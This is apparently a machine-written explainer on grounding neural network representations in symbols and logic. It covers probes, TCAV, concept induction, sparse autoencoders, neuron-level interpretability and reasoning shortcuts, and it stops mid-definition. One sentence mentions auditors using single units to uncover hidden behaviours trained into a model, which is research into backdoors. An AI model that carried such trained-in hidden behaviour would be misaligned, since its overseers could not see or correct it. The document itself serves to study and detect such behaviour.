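# Translating neural network representations into symbols and logic in explainable AI

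## Why explaining a neural network requires translation

Research in explainable AI (XAI) tries to make the outputs of systems such as neural networks understandable to the people who rely on them. For example, a network that sorts photographs might label a picture of a zebra "zebra". A person justifying the same label would probably say that the animal is horse-like and striped. The network computes the label through arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and no such sentence appears in that computation.

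The arithmetic in a neural network is simple. The network consists of units arranged in successive layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight (a number set during training), adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, for instance one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activation. A layer's activations for one picture form its activation vector. For the zebra picture, a layer of 512 units might produce a vector of 512 numbers that begins 0.00, 2.31, 0.07, 1.12.

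The vector and the sentence both describe the same picture. The network's later layers compute with the vector, while a zoologist can check or dispute the sentence. Explaining the network means translating the vector into a sentence that reflects what the vector encodes.

### Units, concepts and symbols

A concept here is a property that a person can name and recognise, such as "striped". Translation would be easy if every concept had its own unit, which researchers call a local representation. In a distributed representation, each concept is spread over many units and each unit helps represent many concepts. The invented numbers below show both arrangements in a layer of four units.

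| Coding | Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | horse-like | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Local | striped | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Distributed | horse-like | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Distributed | striped | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A reader can tell whether the picture contains stripes from unit 2 alone in the local code. In the distributed code, a high value on unit 3 could come from a horse, stripes or both, so the reader needs the pattern across all four units to distinguish these cases.

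The other side of the translation needs discrete names. A symbol is such a name for a concept, in a form that rules can use. A predicate is a symbol that works as a function: Striped(x) takes a picture x and returns true or false, or else a degree of truth between 0 and 1, say 0.8 for a picture with faint stripes. Logical connectives join predicates together. Take three pictures, of a zebra, a plain brown horse and a tiger. "Horse(x) and Striped(x)" is true of the zebra alone. "Horse(x) or Striped(x)" is true of all three, and "not Striped(x)" only of the brown horse. The connective "if" gives the rule that matters here:

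for every x: if Horse(x) and Striped(x), then Zebra(x)

Here Zebra(x) means that the network outputs "zebra". A single picture can break the rule only if it shows a striped, horse-like animal that the network labels as something else, so the tiger doesn't test the rule.

The fidelity of such a rule is the share of inputs on which the rule and the network give the same output. If they give the same label to 940 of 1,000 photographs, fidelity is 94%. Fidelity measures agreement with the network, not accuracy, so if the network labels a horse in a striped blanket "zebra", a faithful explanation must do the same. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, in *Symbols and Neurons* (2026), a review of 273 studies of symbolic explanation in deep learning, warn that a symbolic description that departs from the model's decisions may mislead its readers. They also cite a more modest standard from earlier work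 on large networks, which is that each reported rule should hold for the network, even though a complete set of rules may be out of reach.

### Two stages, and what "and" leaves out

Translating the network takes two stages. The first, grounding, defines which activation patterns a symbol stands for, and so determines when Striped(x) is true inside the layer. Researchers often do this with a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept in activation vectors. The second, logical combination, describes how the grounded symbols jointly lead to the output.

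Either stage can go wrong on its own. Someone might find the right patterns for "horse-like" and "striped" but join them with "or", so that the explanation predicts the network will label every brown horse "zebra". Or the rule might have the right form, but the pattern named "striped" might actually respond to dry grass.

Wagner and Garcez work on combining neural networks with symbolic logic, a field called neurosymbolic AI. In *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment*, they treat explanation as communication between two levels, with logic as the common language. Their method maps both the network's outputs and patterns inside it onto predicates, and a user then queries how one predicate relates to another. The logical operators express whether two concepts must occur together, whether either is enough, or whether one rules out the other.

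They describe first-order logic, which uses predicates and phrases such as "for every x", as only "a relevant approximation of the processes at play". A network might give stripes a great deal of weight on a horse-shaped body, some weight on a donkey-shaped one and almost none on a cushion, with every gradation in between. The formula "horse-like and striped" expresses the type of relation but not these gradations. The interaction between the concepts is the part of their joint effect that is not the sum of their separate effects, and a short formula may capture only some of it.

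### Exact descriptions that explain nothing

An approximate explanation of a neural network can be useful even when an exact description is available. Anyone who has the weights and the input picture can recompute every activation and the output exactly. But a network may well have 25 million weights. Reading them at one per second, day and night, would take more than nine months, and the reader would still not know whether stripes in the picture affected the output.

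Logic alone doesn't explain a network if it starts from the wrong vocabulary, such as pixel values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each with a limited set of possible values, so in principle some formula over pixel values is true of exactly those pictures that the network labels "zebra". That formula would be enormous, since even black-and-white pictures of ten by ten pixels come in about 10^30 varieties. And if the zebra moves slightly to the left, different parts of the formula make it true, although nothing of interest to a human reader has changed. Wagner and Garcez argue that in computer vision, pixel logic may be precise but is useless in practice because it is at the wrong level of abstraction. They want the logic to start from objects, shapes and colours.

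The case for stating knowledge as rules in words is older than deep learning. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988), a paper about the neural-network approach to the mind, gave three reasons for doing so. Many people have access to a rule in words, different people can check whether a conclusion follows from it, and a novice can apply it without long experience of the subject. A network's connection strengths have none of these advantages. Smolensky thought connection strengths might well be the right description of what a native speaker knows, but he still insisted that the science of language should, as far as possible, consist of laws in words.

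Symbolic explanations can also be hard to understand. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s reasoned with explicit rules, and MYCIN, an early medical one, could list the rules that had led to a diagnosis. Such a list has an advantage over a vector of 512 numbers, but a trace of hundreds of rule applications can still be too complex to read. Stan and colleagues note that symbolic form does not guarantee that people will understand an explanation. Their understanding also depends on the logical form of the rules, the number of predicates, the length of the clauses, and whether the names mean something in the reader's own field. An explanation can therefore fail because it is unfaithful to the network or because it is unreadable, and fixing one of these problems often makes the other worse.

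### Harnad: where symbols get their meaning

How exact could a readable translation be? Around 1990, philosophers and cognitive scientists argued over a similar question about human minds, and their positions also apply to neural networks.

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how a symbol can mean anything. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would find only more symbols in each entry and never reach a meaning. A computer that manipulates symbols purely by their shape is in the same position. People supply the meaning when they interpret its symbols.

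Harnad's proposed solution starts from perception. A person first forms internal copies of what the senses deliver, which are enough for judging whether two horses look alike. But the copies of horses, donkeys and mules blend into one another, so naming a horse requires a detector that keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from whatever one might confuse with them. He thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning such detectors. Once "horse" and "stripes" each have a detector, a description that combines them, "horse" and "stripes", is enough to define the new symbol "zebra". Someone who had never seen a zebra could in principle recognise one at first sight from that description.

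Explaining a neural network reverses Harnad's symbol grounding problem. Harnad started with symbols and looked for something to connect them to, while a person explaining a network starts with activation patterns and looks for names for them. Both need a link between symbols and what they represent. Without that link, a formula about horses and stripes only relates words to other words, as a dictionary entry does.

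On this view, the combination of symbols can be exact, because "zebra" means only "horse" and "stripes" together. Errors come from the detectors for those two symbols. Harnad described the features a network learns as provisional, because they sort the confusable cases encountered so far but may fail on a new one. "Zebra" gets its grounding from "horse" and "stripes", so it also inherits their mistakes. If each detector is right on 95% of pictures and their errors are independent, both are right on only about 90%.

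Harnad also distinguished following a rule from behaving in accordance with one. A thermostat behaves in accordance with the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", yet the rule is not written anywhere in it. Following a rule, in his strict sense, requires an explicit representation whose parts can recombine with others in a system. He argued that networks do not meet that standard, even though people can interpret individual internal states. So a rule with 100% fidelity would establish that the network behaves in accordance with it, but not whether anything inside the network corresponds to "horse", "stripes" and "and".

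### Smolensky: symbols as an approximation

Smolensky instead attributed the limit to how concepts interact. In the networks he considered, a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. The units follow exact equations, but nobody has written equations for the patterns. An analyst must work out how the patterns affect one another and can usually do so only approximately, so descriptions in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or imprecise.

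If the layer in the table above adds the patterns for "horse-like" and "striped", the zebra picture produces 1.0, 1.0, 1.3, 0.5, which can be split back into the two patterns. Smolensky noted that in a purely linear network, where every activation is a weighted sum, the laws for concepts have the same form as the laws for units. However, such networks can't compute very much. If activations can't exceed 1.0, unit 3 produces 1.0 instead of 1.3. The shortfall of 0.3 appears only when both concepts are present, so it can't be assigned to either one alone.

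He illustrated the point with a cup of coffee, using a procedure that Zenon Pylyshyn, a critic of connectionism, had suggested in a 1984 debate. Subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee leaves a pattern that represents coffee, but only coffee as found in cups. It includes features such as brown liquid touching porcelain, which are present only because the coffee is in a cup. Starting with a can of coffee, or a man with coffee, would leave a different pattern. The various coffee patterns share a family resemblance, but no single one is the pattern for coffee.

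A symbolic description that only approximates a network can still be exact under some conditions. Smolensky described a small network that answered questions about an electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance goes up. It always reached the answer that Ohm's law requires if the question was well posed and it had unlimited time, as though the law were written inside it. When it had contradictory information or too little time, it satisfied as many of its constraints as it could and might break the law. Theிstatement "the network obeys Ohm's law" is therefore exact within a certain range but false outside it. Smolensky compared this to the relation between classical and quantum mechanics, and he thought an important task of theory was to say where the symbolic approximation holds and why.

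This evidence is suggestive at best. The coffee features were imaginary, the circuit network's designers built in its expertise by hand, and Smolensky said he was formulating a hypothesis, not arguing for its truth. But it gives the explainer a definite task, which is to report each rule with the range of inputs on which it holds.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn: real parts or mere labels

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), thought that approximate symbols were inadequate for a theory of thought. They compared two machines that infer A from "A and B". One writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The other is a network in which a node labeled "A and B" excites a node labeled "A". On the tape, the expression "A and B" contains the expression "A", and the machine responds to that structure. In the network,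 only the label has parts, and swapping the labels would not change how the network runs.

When someone explains a network by attaching names to its states, the names may be apt and the formula well formed, but the logical structure may still exist only in the notation.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument for real structure was systematicity. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". This is to be expected if both thoughts consist of the same parts in different positions, but it is hard to explain if each thought is an unstructured whole. Similarly, anything that is a brown cow is brown and is a cow, and the same pattern holds for red squares and many other phrases. They concluded that thought requires symbols with real parts, and that a network could at most implement such a system, as electronic circuits implement a computer program.

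On this view, if a network implements a symbol system, its reasoning can be described exactly in symbols, and explaining it resembles recovering a program from the circuits that run it. Otherwise, no symbolic account describes how the network works, however often their outputs agree. Even when a network does implement a symbol system, the explainer need not find a stored rule. Harnad was stricter about this, but Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed a symbolic machine's rules to be wired in, provided that the structured expressions on which the wiring operates are explicit.

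Smolensky answered that the argument worked only against networks that give each concept its own unit, because distributed patterns have parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that distribution makes no difference, since a pattern can spread over a thousand units without any part of it having a meaning. Two decades later, McLaughlin (2009) still posed the challenge as a dilemma in *Systematicity redux*: a network theory that cannot explain systematic thought is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is not an alternative to one.

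Much of the disagreement is about how much a part can change with context and still count as the same part. Fodor and Pylyshyn required a word to make approximately the same contribution wherever it occurs. Smolensky's patterns for coffee vary with context, but he thought they were similar enough to function almost as a single symbol would. This was hard to settle for the human mind. In an artificial network, researchers can record the pattern for "striped" on a horse and on a cushion, compare the two, and check whether later layers respond to both in the same way. The more closely the patterns match, the more exactly the single word "striped" can translate them.

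## Attaching a symbol to an activation pattern

A researcher has to find the pattern for "striped" before comparing how it appears on a horse and on a cushion. Researchers can start from the concept and search a layer for a matching pattern, or start from a single unit and look for a name that fits it. They can also extract recurring patterns from a large set of activation vectors and name them afterwards.

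### Starting from a concept

Someone who wants to ground "striped" collects pictures with stripes and pictures without, runs them all through the network, and records the activation vector h that one layer produces for each. They then train a probe to separate the two groups. The usual probe is a weighted sum, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1:

truth = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w·h multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training adjusts w and b, but not the network's own weights, until the output is close to 1 for striped pictures and close to 0 for the others.

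Suppose a layer has two units and training ends with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. For a picture with h = (1.2, 0.4):

w·h + b = 2 × 1.2 − 1 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) ≈ 0.82

So Striped(x) is true of this picture to degree 0.82. A picture with h = (0.3, 0.9) gives a sum of −0.8 and a degree of 0.31. The boundary between the two groups is the straight line where the sum is zero. The degree measures the probe's confidence that a picture is striped, rather than how stripy it is, because the training labels were only yes and no. A picture with faint stripes could well score higher than one with bold stripes.

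Using a probe assumes that the examples represent the concept and that a flat boundary can separate their activations from those of other examples. If every striped picture also shows dry grass, the probe may detect grass instead of stripes. A probe can only find concepts that somebody thought to look for.

An accurate probe shows that a layer contains information about stripes, but the later layers might not use it. In 2018 Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which measures how the network's output responds to a concept. The weights w point in the direction that increases the probe's output fastest. Scaled to length 1, they form a concept activation vector, here (0.89, −0.45). For each zebra picture, the researcher calculates how much the network's "zebra" output would change if h moved a tiny step in that direction. The TCAV score is the share of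 zebra pictures for which the output would rise.

The table below shows the calculation for four pictures, using invented numbers. The last column is the sum of the two sensitivities, each multiplied by the matching part of the concept vector.

| Zebra picture | Sensitivity of "zebra" output to unit 1 | Sensitivity to unit 2 | Change along the concept vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | +0.67 |
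| B | 0.4 | −0.2 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.04 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.22 |

Three of the four changes are positive, so the score is 0.75. The score doesn't measure how much stripes matter, because picture C counts as much as picture A even though its effect is about fifteen times smaller.

If the later layers only computed a weighted sum, the sensitivities would be the same for every picture and the score could only be 0 or 1. A score of 0.75 means that the effect of stripes depends on what else the activation vector encodes, but it doesn't identify what the stripes interact with.

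### Starting from a unit

Network Dissection works in the opposite direction, starting with one unit (a "neuron" in most of the literature) and a collection of pictures in which people have marked colours, textures, materials, parts and objects pixel by pixel. In each picture, the method finds the region where the unit's activation exceeds a threshold and measures its overlap with the region marked for each label. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If a unit is active on 400 pixels, annotators marked 250 pixels as "zebra", and 200 pixels are in both regions, the score is 200/450, or 0.44. The label with the highest score becomes the unit's name.

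Compositional explanations extend the search to formulas. Suppose the same unit is also active on crosswalks, which cover another 150 pixels, 140 of them inside the unit's region. "Zebra or crosswalk" then scores 340/460, or 0.74. The formula fits better, but it doesn't show whether the unit responds to stripes, which zebras and crosswalks have in common, or to two things that are unrelated within the network. Researchers who applied the method found both kinds of unit.

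Concept induction replaces pixel regions with logical inference. Its inputs are a set of positive examples, a set of negative examples, and a knowledge base that lists what each example contains and how classes of things are related (every skyscraper is a building, for instance). It returns a logical expression, such as "contains a road and contains a car", that should follow from the knowledge base for every positive example and for no negative one. If no expression separates the two sets perfectly, the program returns approximations and scores them by coverage:

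coverage = (positives that satisfy the expression + negatives that do not) / all examples

In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) applied concept induction to a network that sorts photographs with about 86% accuracy into ten kinds of scene, such as "kitchen", "highway" and "skyscraper". For each of the 64 units in a late layer, the positive examples were pictures that produced at least 80% of the unit's maximum activation, and the negative examples were pictures that produced 20% or less. The knowledge base listed the objects in each picture and placed them in a hierarchy of about two million classes taken from Wikipedia.

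Fourteen units never became active, and the other fifty each received a label with a coverage of at least 0.96. However, high coverage is easy to reach when most examples are negative. With 10 positive and 990 negative examples, an expression that is false of every picture scores 0.99. Dalal and colleagues therefore tested each label on new pictures, which they found by searching Google Images for its words. One unit, labelled "paper towels and jar", had a coverage of 0.999, but none of the 87 new pictures for that label activated it. Another, labelled "dishcloth and toaster", was activated by 16% of the new pictures for its label and 39% of the pictures for other labels.

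A label counted as confirmed if at least 80% of its new pictures activated the unit. Twenty units passed, with 19 distinct labels. On a further set of held-out pictures, a statistical test compared each unit's activations for its own label with its activations for all the others. Only "building" failed, leaving 18 distinct labels. The "crosswalk" unit did particularly well, activating for 43 of 47 held-out crosswalk pictures, compared with 29% of the other pictures. Most of the crosswalk pictures that failed to activate it were computer-generated, whereas the network had learned from photographs.

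The 80% rule ignores how often a unit responds to pictures it shouldn't. The unit for "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a highway, was active for 96% of the pictures of one and for 85% of the pictures without one. A symbol that is true of nearly everything is of little use in a rule. Raising the threshold helps. Only 3% of the other pictures pushed this unit above 60% of its maximum, although a stricter threshold can also exclude genuine cases. Dalal and colleagues also tried requiring several units to be active together. Their results for "skyscraper" show the trade-off:

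| Units that must all be active | Share of skyscraper pictures | Share of other pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% |
| 22 and 54 | 97.2% | 47.4% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% |

This is what one would expect from a distributed representation.

Dalal and colleagues call the rate in the last column an error margin and interpret it as the chance that a detection is wrong. This is a mistake when the concept is rare. Their "buffet" unit exceeded 20% of its maximum for about 12% of the pictures without a buffet. If one picture in a hundred shows a buffet, 10,000 pictures include 9,900 without one. About 1,225 of those would activate the unit, as would at most 100 pictures with a buffet. More than nine in ten detections would then be wrong, rather than the 12% their interpretation implies.

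The study also compared concept induction with two alternatives. CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and text to match units to 20,000 common English words, produced confirmed labels for 8 units, only 5 of them distinct. The language model GPT-4, given lists of the objects in the positive and negative pictures, produced confirmed labels for 27 units, 14 of them distinct. GPT-4 therefore labeled the most units, though concept induction produced more distinct labels. Many of GPT-4's labels, such as "bathroom" and "living room", repeat the network's output categories, so they explain little about how the network reaches those outputs. In a separate assessment, though, people found GPT-4's labels easier to understand.

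The same unit passed the test for both "crosswalk" and "street scene". Of the pictures labelled "crosswalk", 89% activated the unit, compared with 29% of the others. For "street scene" the figures were 92% and 30%, so the test gives almost no reason to prefer one label over the other.

Concept induction can find only concepts that can be expressed in the vocabulary of its knowledge base. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) replaced object names with measurements in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*. They studied networks that classify photographs of crops, weeds and flowers. Some of these networks do surprisingly well on patches of 20 by 20 pixels that show mostly background. On one two-class dataset, their accuracy on such patches ranged from 85.6% to 92.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. To find out what the units were responding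 to, the study described each patch with 338 measurements of properties such as texture and edges, divided the range of each measurement into intervals, and searched for expressions over those intervals.

Five datasets, four network designs, three depths and five patch positions gave 105,000 combinations of a unit and a family of measurements. After the search and several filters, 48,013 were left for testing on held-out patches. The study accepted a combination if the unit's activation was significantly higher, by a sizeable margin, on patches that satisfied the expression. It accepted 13,164, which is 27.4% of those tested and 12.5% of the original combinations. The acceptance rate was 64.5% for edge measurements but only 4.5% for brightness histograms. For one family of shape measurements, all 7,759 runs that returned an expression returned only "Thing", which is true of every patch.

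The success rate averaged 40.2% in the middle layers and 12.0% in the deepest. The drop probably reflects the vocabulary more than the units, because deep layers tend to respond to whole objects, which texture measurements describe badly. The candidate measurements also differed between layers, since the researchers used a language model to choose which ones to test at each depth. A successful expression might be "the third Gabor texture measurement is between 0.105 and 0.150", which is a valid predicate, but few people could look at a patch and tell whether it is true.

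### Letting the directions emerge first

Probes and unit labels both need a list of candidate concepts. Without such a list, researchers have to find the network's own building blocks, which may not be its units. Anthropic (2023) argued that individual units aren't a natural basis for humans to understand a network. The leading explanation for this was superposition, the idea that a layer represents many more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly.

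The smallest example of superposition has three concepts and two units. Each concept is an arrow of length 1 in a plane, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart. A probe reads a concept by taking the dot product of the activation vector and that concept's arrow. With only concept A present, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others, so a threshold at zero gives the right answer. With B and C both present, each reads only 0.5, because each partly cancels the other. Superposition therefore works as long as few concepts are present at once, and it works better in large layers. Two random directions in a layer of 512 units typically overlap by only about 0.04, so the layer can hold far more than 512 nearly perpendicular directions.

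A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover such directions. Its only input is a large collection of activation vectors. For each vector x, an encoder E computes a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and a decoder D uses those numbers to rebuild x as a weighted sum of directions called dictionary elements. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give the quantity that training minimises:

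‖x − D·ReLU(E·x)‖² + λ‖ReLU(E·x)‖₀

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second is a penalty equal to λ times the number of dictionary elements in use. In practice, researchers replace this number with a smoother quantity because training needs one that changes gradually. Afterwards, a person or a language model names an element based on the inputs that activate it most strongly.

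In the four-unit layer used earlier, the pattern for "horse-like" was (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.0) and the pattern for "striped" was (0.1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5). Their sum, the pattern for a zebra, was (1.0, 1.0, 1.3, 0.5). A dictionary with one element for each concept rebuilds the zebra pattern exactly, with a penalty of 2λ. Adding an element for the whole zebra pattern reduces the penalty to λ, and the reconstruction is just as good. So if zebras are common enough to justify a separate element, the penalty favours a single "zebra" direction over the combination of "horse-like" and "striped". An explainer hoping to find that conjunction would then find only one symbol. The method assumes that the network uses the sparsest description, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

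A plain probe has an advantage over directions found without labels when people can already name a concept and give examples of it, because the probe is trained to detect that concept. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) observed this difference with single units of language models. The units they selected generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

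Unlabelled directions are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. In the same study, single units helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had put into a model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which long aimed to break models down completely into understandable components, now gives priority to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. The stated reasons concern the urgency of that work, so the change is not a judgement on sparse autoencoders.

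### Straight directions and circles

Probes, concept vectors and dictionary elements all treat a concept as a direction in activation space. A single unit is also a direction, the one in which only that unit's activation changes. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks are organised this way. Engels and colleagues divide it into the claims that every representation in a large language model lies along a line, and that the model's internal state is a sum of a few of these representations at a time.

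A good deal of evidence supports straight directions. Researchers have found them in language models for the truth of a statement and for latitude and longitude, among other things. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues trained two probes for each concept in their scene classifier, one with a flat boundary and one with a curved one. For the 69 concepts from concept induction, both kinds averaged about 91.5% accuracy on test pictures. For GPT-4's 21 concepts, the curved boundary raised the average only from 87.6% to 88.9%. However, straight directions were more likely in the layer they examined. A classifier normally computes its final scores as weighted sums of a late layer's activations, so training tends to arrange the information there in a form that weighted sums can use.

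The days of the week fit more easily on a circle than on a line. On a line with Monday at 0 and Sunday at 6, two days after Saturday is 7, which is past the end. On a circle, each day is a turn of about 51 degrees. Saturday is at 257 degrees, and two more days add 103, which makes 360 and returns to Monday. Engels and colleagues found such circles in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped dictionary elements that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time and examined the resulting shapes. Days and months lay in order around a circle in both models, and in GPT-2 the years of the twentieth century did too. Experiments that altered the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that these models use them to solve problems such as adding days to a date.

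Any two numbers can be plotted in a plane, so Engels and colleagues count a feature as two-dimensional only if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into two features that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude don't qualify, because they can vary independently. Dog breeds don't qualify either if each breed has its own direction, because a dog has only one breed. Days arranged in a circle do qualify, because knowing a day's position on one axis always narrows down its position on the other.

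A probe can identify a day correctly without revealing that the days lie on a circle. If the probe for "Monday" points from the centre of the circle to Monday, it reads 1.00 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and less for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday perfectly. Seven such probes would ground seven symbols, but the symbols alone would not contain the order of the days, which the model uses to do its arithmetic. An accurate translation would need a predicate whose value is a position on a circle, or extra rules stating which day follows which.

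This weakens the hypothesis less than it might seem to. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles from Anthropic, distinguishes the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they behave linearly, meaning roughly that they add up and scale as vectors do. The note is concerned mainly with the second claim. It says that most existing methods would probably adapt with little change if some features need several dimensions, whereas a failure of linearity would force the field to rethink its approach. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense, since each lies within a small flat subspace that adds to the others. The circles are still inconvenient for someone writing rules, because a yes-or-no symbol is no longer the natural translation.

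### The case for single units

In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had abandoned single units because they misread the evidence. That evidence included a 2023 rating exercise on a small language model, in which the median unit scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. It also included an automated study from the same year, which Cammarata had started at OpenAI and which found only about 1.7% of units interpretable.

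The most famous tangled unit, in the early image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage of the essay, Cammarata now thinks the unit detects a V shape they share. A search for logical formulas could have labelled it "cat or car" with a good score and missed the shared shape. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. At least 99% of the units in the new version's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original's.

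On this account, much of the remaining untidiness arises as units come to detect more things. Cammarata describes a unit in a language model that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, but no single property covers everything the unit detects. These inputs resemble the coffee patterns that Smolensky described, which are related but share no core.

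For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a unit's positive or negative activations taken separately) have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata notes that these preliminary figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. For example, a unit that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to steam engines and to sea voyages in general.

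The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests whether those weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few specialised groups of units called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction error, or loss, by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of each unit. Using the description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the unit from random text with 95% accuracy.

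Random text is an easy comparison because the description "ships" would separate passages about the Titanic from random ones almost perfectly, even if the unit ignored every other ship. A harder test in the same paper used the description to simulate a unit's strong activations token by token. Using the simulated values in place of the real ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the unit off. This is considerable evidence that the descriptions are informative but incomplete.

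Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely using its units as using the dictionary elements of sparse autoencoders. If so, it may be unnecessary to train a second network to get a sparse description.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, disputes how far the sparsity result extends. The study tested 23 open models and measured how many units each must keep per token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many units, so the number it needs rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. Even in Tigges and colleagues' own model, the required share is 12% once the units that are always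 switched on count too.

The two sides partly measure different things. Even if each of 286,000 units had a perfect name, nobody could read the full account of a single token. But an explanation of one answer may need far fewer units, and that is usually the kind of explanation readers want. With so many units, no short list of named ones can account for everything the model does.

Some critics reject the broader optimism, though *Media Monitor* quotes no experiments against it. It reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

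Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a unit adds to the model's output as well as what makes it active. Each unit in the layers they studied adds one fixed vector, multiplied by the unit's activation, to the model's running state. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One unit in Llama 3.1 8B helps the model produce the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate this unit cover two unrelated subjects, and an automated description based on such texts doesn't include "John", even though the unit's effect on the output is simple. "John" is therefore a good symbol for the unit in a rule about what the model will write next, but a rule about what the model has just read would need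 a different one.

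## When a symbol means something other than its name

When researchers name a unit or a direction, they have at least looked at what activates it. In some systems, however, engineers choose the symbols and write the rules first, and training then determines which inputs make each symbol true. Training doesn't guarantee that a symbol will mean what the engineers intended by its name.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

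*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews this problem for systems with two parts. A neural network, the concept extractor, takes a picture and assigns a truth value to each symbol. A logical layer then applies fixed rules to those values to produce the answer. The training data usually contain only pictures and correct answers, because labelling every concept in every picture is expensive. A reasoning shortcut occurs when such a system answers correctly even though its symbols have the wrong meanings.

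Their main example is a car that must decide from a dashcam picture whether to stop:

Stop(x) if and only if Pedestrian(x) or RedLight(x)

The road has four possible states: clear, red light only, pedestrian only, or both. Suppose the concept extractor can learn to report any of the four states for each true one. To answer correctly, it must report a clear road as clear, since that is the only state in which the car may go. It can report each of the other three as any of those three, because they all lead to "stop". So 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings give perfect answers, and in 26 of them at least one symbol is sometimes wrong.

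One of the 26 reports "red light only" whenever there is any reason to stop. No test of the car's decisions can reveal this as long as the rule stays the same. Marconato and colleagues then move the extractor to an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians:

| True state | State reported by the shortcut | Ordinary rule, either way | Emergency rule, correct symbols | Emergency rule, shortcut |
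|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Red light only | Stop | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | Stop | **Go** |
| Both | Red light only | Stop | Stop | **Go** |

The shortcut also makes the explanation wrong, even when the rule hasn't changed. For a picture of a pedestrian at a green light, the system would report a red light as its reason for stopping. The rule's fidelity is still necessarily 100%, because the system computes its answer by applying the rule to its symbols. Formal verification has the same limitation. An engineer could validly prove that the car always stops when Pedestrian(x) is true, but the proof would not show that the car stops for people on the road.

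Marconato and colleagues think the error is easy to overlook because in ordinary logic programming a symbol means whatever the programmer uses it to mean. They also note that a shortcut does no harm if the only goal is correct answers to the original question. Someone explaining an ordinary network faces the same ambiguity and usually wants more than correct answers. If the only reason to label an activation pattern "pedestrian" is that the resulting rule predicts the network's output, the other 26 assignments are equally well supported.

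### How much freedom the rules leave

Let g be the true state, α(g) the state that the extractor reports, and β the function that applies the rules to a state and returns the answer. For extractors that always report the same state for the same true one, a mapping α is a reasoning shortcut if

- α(g) ≠ g for at least one state g, and
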